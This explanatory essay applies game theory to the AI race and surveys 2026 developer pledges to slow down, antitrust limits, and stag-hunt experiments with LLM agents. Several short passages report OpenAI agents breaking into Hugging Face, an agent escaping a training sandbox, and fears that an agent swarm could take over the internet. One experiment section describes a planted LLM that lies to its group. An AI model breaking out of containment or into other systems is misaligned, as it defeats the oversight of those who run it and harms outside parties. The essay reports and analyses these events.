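A philosophy teacher answers Aschenbrenner and Ash with a small model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026. Two sides each choose to pause or build. If both pause, nothing changes, and each gets 0. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that the AI causes a catastrophe, which gives both sides *D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Your average payoffs are:

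- (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* if you build and the other side pauses
- (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD* if you pause and the other side builds
- (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD* if both build

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 12% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, other pauses | +0.50 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.80 |
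| You pause, other builds | −1.40 | −1.96 | −2.60 |

At 5%, you would rather build alone than pause together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 12% and 20%, you would rather pause together, so it is a stag hunt. The switch comes where the expected harm from building alone, *p*|*D*|, equals the expected gain, (1 − *p*)*W*. A joint pause is therefore an equilibrium when

p > W/(W + |D|).

The line is at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if catastrophe were exactly as bad as winning is good.

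The post's author thinks a ratio of nine is conservative, and adds that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. One commenter objects that someone who hopes to shape the whole long-term future might value winning as much as survival, which would raise the threshold back to 50%.

### Stable, but too risky to choose

The post covers only whether a joint pause can be an equilibrium. We can also use the model to work out how sure each side would have to be that the other will pause before pausing itself.

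If you pause and the other side builds, you lose (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 compared with building too. If you build and the other side pauses, you lose *p*|*D*| − (1 − *p*)*W* compared with a joint pause. The required confidence is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. With the payoffs above, it simplifies to

(1 − p)/(9p).

At exactly *p* = 10%, you would have to be certain that the other side will pause. At 12% you have to be about 81% sure, and at 20% about 44%. Building remains the risk-dominant choice until *p* reaches about 18%.

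The next table shows how these figures change with the payoff for losing. A loser who shares in the benefits might get 0, while one who sees losing as no better than extinction gets −9.

| Chance of catastrophe | *L* = 0 | *L* = −1 | *L* = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 69% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 64% |

The post is right that *L* does not move the 10% line. But *L* strongly affects whether pausing is sensible, so Aschenbrenner and Ash have a point about how bad losing would be, even if the game is a stag hunt. A required confidence of 80% is high. In the early laboratory stag hunt with that figure, players overwhelmingly chose hare.

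The table also contradicts Katzke and Futerman's claim that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. At *p* = 20%, changing *L* from −1 to −9 widens that gap from 1.8 to 5 but raises the required confidence from 44% to 80%. A worse race makes an agreement more desirable, but it can also make trusting the other side more dangerous.

### Can a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

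Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous catastrophe would not stop a race that is already under way. For example, suppose the first side to deploy an AI gains 10 if the AI is safe, and the other side gains nothing. Deploying it costs 1 and carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100.

- Leading is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13.
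- Following is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Both figures include the same loss of 20 from the catastrophe, so it cancels out. Each side would rather lead, even though it expects to lose 13 by doing so. Leading would still be 7 better than following if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

The 2026 model gives the same result for a side that is certain its rival will build. That side gains (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 by building too, regardless of *D*, so joint building is an equilibrium whenever there is some chance of success.

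But Tan's comparison assumes that if you wait, your rival will deploy. If your rival might wait too, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. If both sides get 0 when neither deploys, waiting is better in the example as long as your rival has more than a 35% chance of waiting. If the catastrophe were a loss of 200 instead of 100, the threshold would be 17.5%. So a larger shared catastrophe can deter a developer, but only one that thinks its rival might also be deterred.

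### Secrecy and the number of developers

Above the 10% line, the race remains a stag hunt rather than reverting to a prisoner's dilemma even if developers can build in secret, because building alone is worse than a joint pause even if nobody notices. Secrecy doesn't change how confident you must be that your rival is pausing, but it makes that confidence harder to reach. Suppose you are 70% sure that your rival is pausing, and your inspections never raise false alarms and would catch a cheat 80% of the time, the detection rate Young assumes. If they find nothing, your confidence should rise to 92%, which is enough even when *p* is 12%. Below the line, secrecy is a much bigger problem, because only the threat of punishment sustains the pause.

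Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. They accept that detection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

Adding developers doesn't change the 10% line, since someone who builds while all the others pause faces the same gamble. But a single builder can ruin the pause, as in a stag hunt that needs every hunter. If the required confidence that everyone else will pause stays at 44%, a developer with four rivals who decide independently has to be about 82% sure that each will pause. If the required confidence is 81%, the developer has to be 95% sure of each.

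A developer needs less confidence that others will join a pause if it first pauses briefly to see whether they do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) favours pauses that end if others do not follow. Suppose both sides are building, *p* is 20%, and a trial pause would cut your chance of winning from 50% to 40%. You lose 0.16 if the other side ignores you and gain 1.8 if it joins you for good. The trial is worthwhile if you think there is at least an 8% chance that the other side will join for good.

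### What can bring back the prisoner's dilemma

The 10% threshold applies to each side's own estimate of the risk. If one side puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist gains 0.5 by building while the other side pauses. The pessimist can foresee this and builds too. Assurance won't help, because the optimist already believes that the other side would like to pause. Getting both to pause requires changing the optimist's estimate or payoffs.

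A milder disagreement about whose AI is riskier only raises the confidence each side needs that the other will pause. An article in TIME described a common worry in 2023 that a pause by a safer lab could leave the future to a more reckless one. Tan calls the extra incentive to build first a "saviour premium". If each side puts the risk at 20% from its own AI and 30% from its rival's, a joint pause is still stable, but the required confidence rises from 44% to 55%.

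The model also assumes that building is equally dangerous whether or not the other side is racing. But a developer whose rivals have paused has time to be careful. If the risk is 15% in a race and only 8% for a lone builder, building while the other side pauses is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = +0.20, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk in a race is 20% instead, the game becomes chicken, because letting a careful rival win (−1.64) is slightly better than racing it (−1.80). Katzke and Futerman rightly cite the danger of haste as a reason not to race, but a joint pause is stable only if building would still be dangerous without the haste.

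An advantage for one side can have a similar effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a side that "pauses" keeps developing slowly and safely, so it can still win. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The results below come from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

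| Equally matched sides | | Leader has an 88% chance at equal effort | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of catastrophe** | **Result** | **Cost of catastrophe** | **Result** |
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Below 1.4 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt | 1.4 to 3.6 | Leader pauses, other side races |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Above 3.6 | Both pause |

In the middle range on the right, the leader is likely to win even at a safe pace, while the weaker side can realistically win only by cutting corners. Reassuring the weaker side would be pointless, because it races precisely when it expects the leader to pause.

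### Whose payoffs count?

The people who decide may not share the public's interests. Roussel and colleagues note that governing parties also have elections to win, which can lead them to favour short-term policies. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, a concentration of power, threatens citizens but may appeal to those who expect to hold it. If a leader values winning at 3 instead of 1, the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt rises from 10% to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. A 20% risk then produces a prisoner's dilemma for leaders, even if the public would be in a stag hunt.

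A commenter on the August post suggests that superintelligence could greatly extend human life. A leader who cares only about living longer, and who expects another 20 years without superintelligence or 1,000 with a safe one, would want somebody to build it unless the risk of catastrophe were above 98%. If both leaders feel this way, they prefer joint building to a joint pause, so there is no dilemma between them. They would also have little reason to hurry, because they would benefit no matter who won and could wait a few years for a safer version. The post's author doubts that most government leaders think about life extension when making these decisions, but says that heads of AI companies might.

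Profits along the way can also tempt developers to speed up. In the basic model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that speeds up is more likely to reach AGI first, but imposes a cost on both countries. Suppose speeding up against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. The expected gain, before the shared cost, is 2.4. If the shared cost is 3, the game is a stag hunt with a required confidence of 2.4/3, or 80%.

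Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so the countries collect an average of nine years' income before it does. If speeding up alone earns just 0.07 more per year than joint restraint, the extra income averages 0.63 in total. That is more than the 0.6 by which the shared cost exceeded the gain, so joint restraint is no longer stable. This assumes that each country sticks to its plan. If the slower country noticed and sped up too, the extra income would not last long.

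### Outsiders who catch up

Even if two leading developers trust each other completely, someone else might keep building while they pause. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) are closing the gap.

Suppose an outsider builds during the pause with probability *u*, its AI is as risky as the two developers' own, and losing to it is as bad for each of them as losing to the other. When *p* is 20%, a joint pause is then worth −2.6*u* to each developer instead of 0. If either could end the race by building first, building alone would be worth −1. That is better than a joint pause once *u* is above about 38%, which puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 69%, they would both rather race than pause together.

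When *p* is 12%, an 11% chance that an outsider builds is enough to turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A short pause gives outsiders less time to catch up, so it may be stable even when a long one would not be.

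## What have AI developers committed to, and on what conditions?

By early December 2026, leaders of the four biggest American AI developers had said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, and two of the companies had delayed training their own models. The four companies had not agreed to slow down together. The table separates wishes, which bind nobody, from conditional commitments, which take effect once others act, and unconditional steps, which go ahead whatever others do.

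| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said or did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did | Conditional |
| 28 July | 1,134 employees | Asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down | Wish |
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training | Unconditional |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Unconditional |
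| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators employee-like access | Unconditional |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman, Hassabis | Endorsed slower development | Wish |
| 29 September | Six companies | Signed a voluntary accord on audits and oversight | Joint, but not a slowdown |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a training delay and a 14-day waiting period | Unconditional |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes | Wish |

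### Summer 2026

Anthropic's June statement resembles the offer to the man in the next valley, but it is weaker than a contract because the company only described what it expected to do, which nobody can enforce. The company also didn't specify who would go first. If two developers both had this policy, each could keep training indefinitely because the other was still training, and neither would break its word. Macy and Evtushenko's group, in which everyone is eager to act but nobody will go first, has the same problem. An assurance contract avoids it because all the promises take effect at once.

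OpenAI held that governments should decide. A government order would work like a binding vote, because everyone would start together and reluctant companies would have to comply, but only within that government's jurisdiction. Until a government issues such an order, a company with this position has not committed to anything.

The employees' petition mentioned in the previous section, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures and gathered more later. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify a speed or what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the signatures did not commit their employers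 to anything.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An employee who privately wanted a way to slow down could now see that more than a thousand others wanted one too, and that they could all see the same list. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

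OpenAI acted alone three weeks later. It paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were early signs that its next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off.

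Neither pause depended on what rivals did. But a developer whose models keep escaping has good reason to stop and fix them even if it cares only about winning, so these pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept the disadvantage of a longer one for everybody's sake.

### 12 September

Siddiqui (2026) wrote on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that at a recent OpenAI staff meeting Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared the next morning.

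Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about these dangers from the weak models of the time. He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

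*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but an hour after the essay appeared he wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

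The quoted replies give no speed, date or condition for slowing down. All four men did publicly favour it in principle. But as in Aumann's stag hunt, a developer that means to keep racing also gains if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to endorse the idea.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he thought need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
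2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it that day. Having evaluators present does not itself slow anything down, but a conditional promise needs someone to check the condition. Evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI but can't check what OpenAI is doing, so Anthropic's June offer, which depended on others slowing down "verifiably", could hardly take effect without some similar arrangement at the other companies.

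The second half of that exchange has begun. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. In a short slowdown, a delay could mean that rivals learn of a breach only after the slowdown has ended.

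### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Neither description implies a legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

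Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is therefore not an agreement to hunt the stag, but it could make such an agreement easier to reach if it leads the companies to give evaluators access. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

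### 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

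Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The purpose is to interrupt the loop in which each model helps build the next.

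The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

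The training delay did much worse. In the group's model, it added only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, holds back the research itself with every new model.

If the low estimate is right, the delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities, so it hardly weakens Anthropic's technical position either. That makes it harder to call the delay a sacrifice, although the commercial cost may still be considerable because customers may have to wait longer for the next model.

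A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether there was any delay, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could settle this sort of question.

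OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

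Both companies also made a commitment that depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on what rivals do. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. A company that would stop in those circumstances doesn't need assurance that others will stop too. But it also judges for itself whether those circumstances have arisen, and it is under competitive pressure to decide that they haven't.

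### What starts a slowdown, and what ends it?

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, was more specific about the conditions. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a test, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safety measures.

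| | What starts the slowdown | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | One developer's model fails a safety test | The developers, a shared auditor or the state, depending on the version | Safety measures reach an agreed level |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer trains a significantly more capable model | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if the agency decides |
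| OpenAI's limits | A model reaches an agreed level of capability | Not specified | The developer shows that it has enough safeguards |

The 2023 scheme deals directly with the fear of falling behind, because a developer that finds a problem stops its rivals as well as itself. It also tempts developers to avoid finding problems, because gentle tests let a developer and its rivals keep working. Alaga and Schuett's four versions differ in how well they deal with this. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the next, they sign an agreement. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and in the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. METR's presence inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is a small move towards a shared auditor, but METR has no power to make either company stop.

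OpenAI's trigger needs a common measure of capability. The company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own results. A single number makes it harder to dispute whether a model has passed a limit, but perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Altman and Brockman want to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

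Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that, as of 8 December, the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed on how to measure progress and when to slow down. This matters even if both sincerely want to slow down. An agreed trigger would let each company predict when the other will act. Without one, either may honestly believe that the moment hasn't come, and the other may take this for cheating.

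The developers also have not settled how many of them must join a slowdown. If each will slow down only when all the others do, a single refusal prevents the slowdown, so they may want conditions that allow for a holdout.

### If Chinese developers stay out

Anthropic's June condition refers to others "near the frontier", and it is unclear whether that includes Chinese companies. Suppose the four American companies each sign a promise to slow down if everyone near the frontier does. If a Chinese developer counts as near the frontier and refuses, none of the four has to slow down. If it doesn't count, the four can slow down without it, but only for a while.

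Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The companies could stop completely for 6 to 12 months or work at half speed for 12 to 24, but either way the total delay would be 6 to 12 months. That is at best the lower end of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. To gain more time, the US would have to lengthen its lead or get China to slow down too.

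This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their speed. They might slow down if part of that speed comes from training on the outputs of American models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes they have started to fall behind since Anthropic and OpenAI made such training harder. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while negotiating with China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

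Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. His group thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an international agreement. The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps towards one. Amodei's November essay mentions a US move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Antitrust law

American law may forbid rival AI developers from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition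 itself was unsafe.

Even a public offer to coordinate can lead to an antitrust accusation. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting its rival Budget to raise prices together, partly through remarks U-Haul's chief executive made on a call with investors. An AI developer's offer to slow down if others do has a similar form, although its purpose is very different.

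The law still gives developers several options. A company may slow down on its own, and following a rival that has slowed down is not in itself an agreement. Companies may lobby together for a law that restricts them all. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared safety standards against the harm to competition instead of condemning the standards outright. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan.

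Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private contract that sets dates or speeds for training, but a much smaller obstacle to evaluators, published test results or one company going first. A legal waiting period avoids the problem because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. A company that cites antitrust law as a reason not to act alone overstates the difficulty.

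### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the developers want rules because they would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made this charge, known as regulatory capture, against an earlier essay by Amodei, which called for letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The article compares that proposal to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs cannot enter the market.

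The comparison is partly fair. Testing and evaluators cost money, and a company as large as Anthropic can afford them more easily than a newcomer can. Developers of open-weight models would also struggle to comply with a rule that assumes a company can withdraw a model after release.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain as self-protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, because their newest models are the most useful for research. Still, a rule can be good for both the public and Anthropic, so Anthropic's motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is worth having.

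### Should one company slow down first?

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also suggested it might be an election-season ploy.

The test is unfair in a stag hunt, where someone who sincerely wants to hunt the stag will still go after a hare if he doubts the others. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If the rival is going to race anyway, the company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

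We can extend his example to find when the company should slow down. If both race and each is equally likely to win, the chance of a good outcome is 70%, and stopping alone lowers it by 10 percentage points. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%. Racing while the rival slows down would then also lower the chance by 10 points, to 80%, so the company should slow down if it is more than 50% sure that the rival will. The company can therefore be honest both in calling for a joint slowdown and in refusing to stop alone.

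Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk much lower if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first, possibly under 1%. A company that believed this would prefer winning the race to a joint slowdown with a 90% chance of going well. Its conditional promise to slow down would be worth little, because it would want to break it as soon as the others had slowed down.

Since Sacks's dare, Anthropic has delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period without any new law. This partly answers Sacks, but Lifland estimates that the slowdown is small. Lifland's group wants a real pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China". Under its plan, the US would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but go as slowly as they could without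 losing.

This resembles the trial pause in the previous section, and the lead over China limits how long it can last. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, a three-month stop would use up a quarter to half of it. Amodei objects to pausing on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a strong argument against an open-ended stop, but a weaker one against a stop that ends before they catch up.

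A three-month pause by American companies would be a more convincing signal than anything they have done so far, because a country that only wanted its rival to slow down would be reluctant to give up three months of its lead. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so the Chinese government might reasonably assume that another pause was only a company repairing its own systems. The pause would be harder to misread if the companies stopped without an incident to explain it, let outsiders verify that they had stopped, and said in advance what would make them start again.

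## How do AI agents play stag hunts?

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and some team tasks succeed only if every member does its part. Researchers have used stag hunts to study how well agents coordinate on such tasks. Most recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), which read the rules of a game as text and reply with a choice.

### Agents that learn from rewards

Earlier experiments used reinforcement learners, programs that learn a strategy by trial and error. In a stag hunt they often settle on hare, because early in training an agent that hunts stag usually does so alone. In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (2017), Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer rewarded an agent for its partner's success as well as its own. The agents then reached the better outcome more often, even when only one of them was rewarded this way.

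The running example shows why this could work. If an agent counts its partner's payoff as well as its own, a joint stag hunt is worth 18 to it, a joint hare hunt 10 and a mismatch 5. If its partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag is the better choice when 18*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 5/18, or about 28%. For a selfish agent, *p* must be above 56%. The prosocial agent will therefore keep hunting stag with a partner that often hunts hare, which gives the partner more chances to discover that hunting stag together has a higher payoff.

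In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), Zhenggang Tang and colleagues instead trained agents in versions of the game with randomly altered rewards, and found cooperative strategies that ordinary training had missed. Both methods require control over an agent's training. Someone who uses a finished LLM can usually change only what it is told and whom it plays with.

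### Four models and one word

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested groups of four LLMs in a stag hunt that succeeds only if all four cooperate. In some groups, each player could first broadcast a single word. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

| Group | No messages | One-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
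| Two models from each of two families | 52.2% | 100% |

The mixed groups were very cautious without messages. Each player gets 10 from a successful hunt, 0 from a failed one and 3 from a hare, so joining is worthwhile if you are more than 30% sure that all three others will join. If the others decide independently, that means being more than about 67% sure of each.

A single model that tends to choose hare could explain much of the gap between the two rows, because every mixed group would include it, while some two-family groups would not.

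Messages had a similar effect in Cooper and colleagues' experiment with human pairs, where a hare hunter also had nothing to gain by lying. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a public goods game, where a free rider gains if others contribute. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128, a drop they attribute to exploitation and costly punishment. When they raised the return on contributions enough that free riding was no longer profitable, everyone contributed and earnings rose slightly.

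### A member who lies

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same game and the same four models, but made one member of each group announce stag and then hunt hare every round. Each group played five rounds and could see the full record of messages and choices. Each version of the experiment had 20 groups.

The hunt succeeded in 77% of rounds when all four members were honest, but it could never succeed when one was a liar. In groups with a liar, the three honest members chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 per round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hare.

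Most of this loss fell on Qwen and Llama, which usually kept trying for stag after the first betrayal and earned 0.45 per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42. These responses may depend on the setting, because GPT-4o always switched for good in groups of four but did so less than half the time in groups of five and six.

The groups made the opposite mistake when the unreliable member hunted hare only half the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 per round, more than the 3 from hunting hare. But they chose stag less and less often, only 12% of rounds succeeded, and they averaged 2.37.

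A threshold of any three of the four members would have dealt with both problems. The three honest members could have ignored the fourth, and at the first round's rate of 98%, all three would have turned up about 94% of the time.

### Who can hear whom

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each honest agent could see. They explained the limits to the agents in some groups, but in others they didn't, and also removed the number of players from the instructions.

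| Whose messages each agent sees | Successful rounds, limits explained | Successful rounds, limits not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central agent's, while that agent sees everyone's | 0% | 80% |

In the middle row, the agents on the left and right saw the same messages, so missing information alone can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about the limits worry about the member they can't hear. That worry is reasonable but seems excessive, because an agent that trusts its two neighbours needs to be only 30% sure of the third member.

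The agents in the first row could see every message in both versions, yet their success rate still differed by 30 points, so something else also affected the results. Leaving out the number of players may have helped by itself, since an agent that doesn't know how many others there are can't tell that one is missing. Hiding the group's size would be a risky way to get cooperation in a real system, because sometimes the missing member really has chosen to hunt hare.

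### Ten copies of one model

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, used ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a hunt that needs all ten. On paper this is much harder than the four-player game:

| | Four players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for successful stag, hare and failed stag | 10, 3, 0 | 20, 12, 0 |
| Required confidence that all the others join | 30% | 60% |
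| Required confidence in each, if they decide independently | 67% | 94% |
| Marginal player's chance under the global-game rule | 25% | 10% |

The rule selects hare in both games, though only narrowly with four players.

The agents could not send messages. After each of the 20 rounds, they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. In some versions they could also see the past choices of particular agents. Each version had 12 runs.

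Ilami and Heydari measured success by the group's total earnings, counting later rounds less. A group that always caught the stag would score 2,566, and one that always hunted hare would score 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 when agents saw no individual choices and 2,408 when they saw everyone's. A round in which the group doesn't catch the stag earns no more than a round of hare hunting, so groups must have caught the stag in at least 53% of rounds in the first case and 85% in the second, again counting later rounds less.

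The difference between these two averages could be due to chance. A run with full information was in fact slightly more likely to score below a run without it than above it, so a few very bad runs probably pulled down the lower average.

These groups usually succeeded without messages in the harder game, while mixed groups of four always failed in the easier one. One reason may be that copies of the same model tend to choose alike. The 94% figure assumes independent decisions, so it may not apply to them. The ten agents also had more rounds to recover from a failure, and their instructions encouraged them to hunt stag. Because of these differences, the two experiments provide little evidence about the effect of group size.

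None of these experiments reports results for a majority threshold. The nearest evidence comes from Ilami and Heydari, who say they required all ten agents because this was the only threshold at which the model did not "trivially coordinate". A majority hunt would presumably have been easy for these agents, but mixed groups or less encouraging instructions could give a different result.

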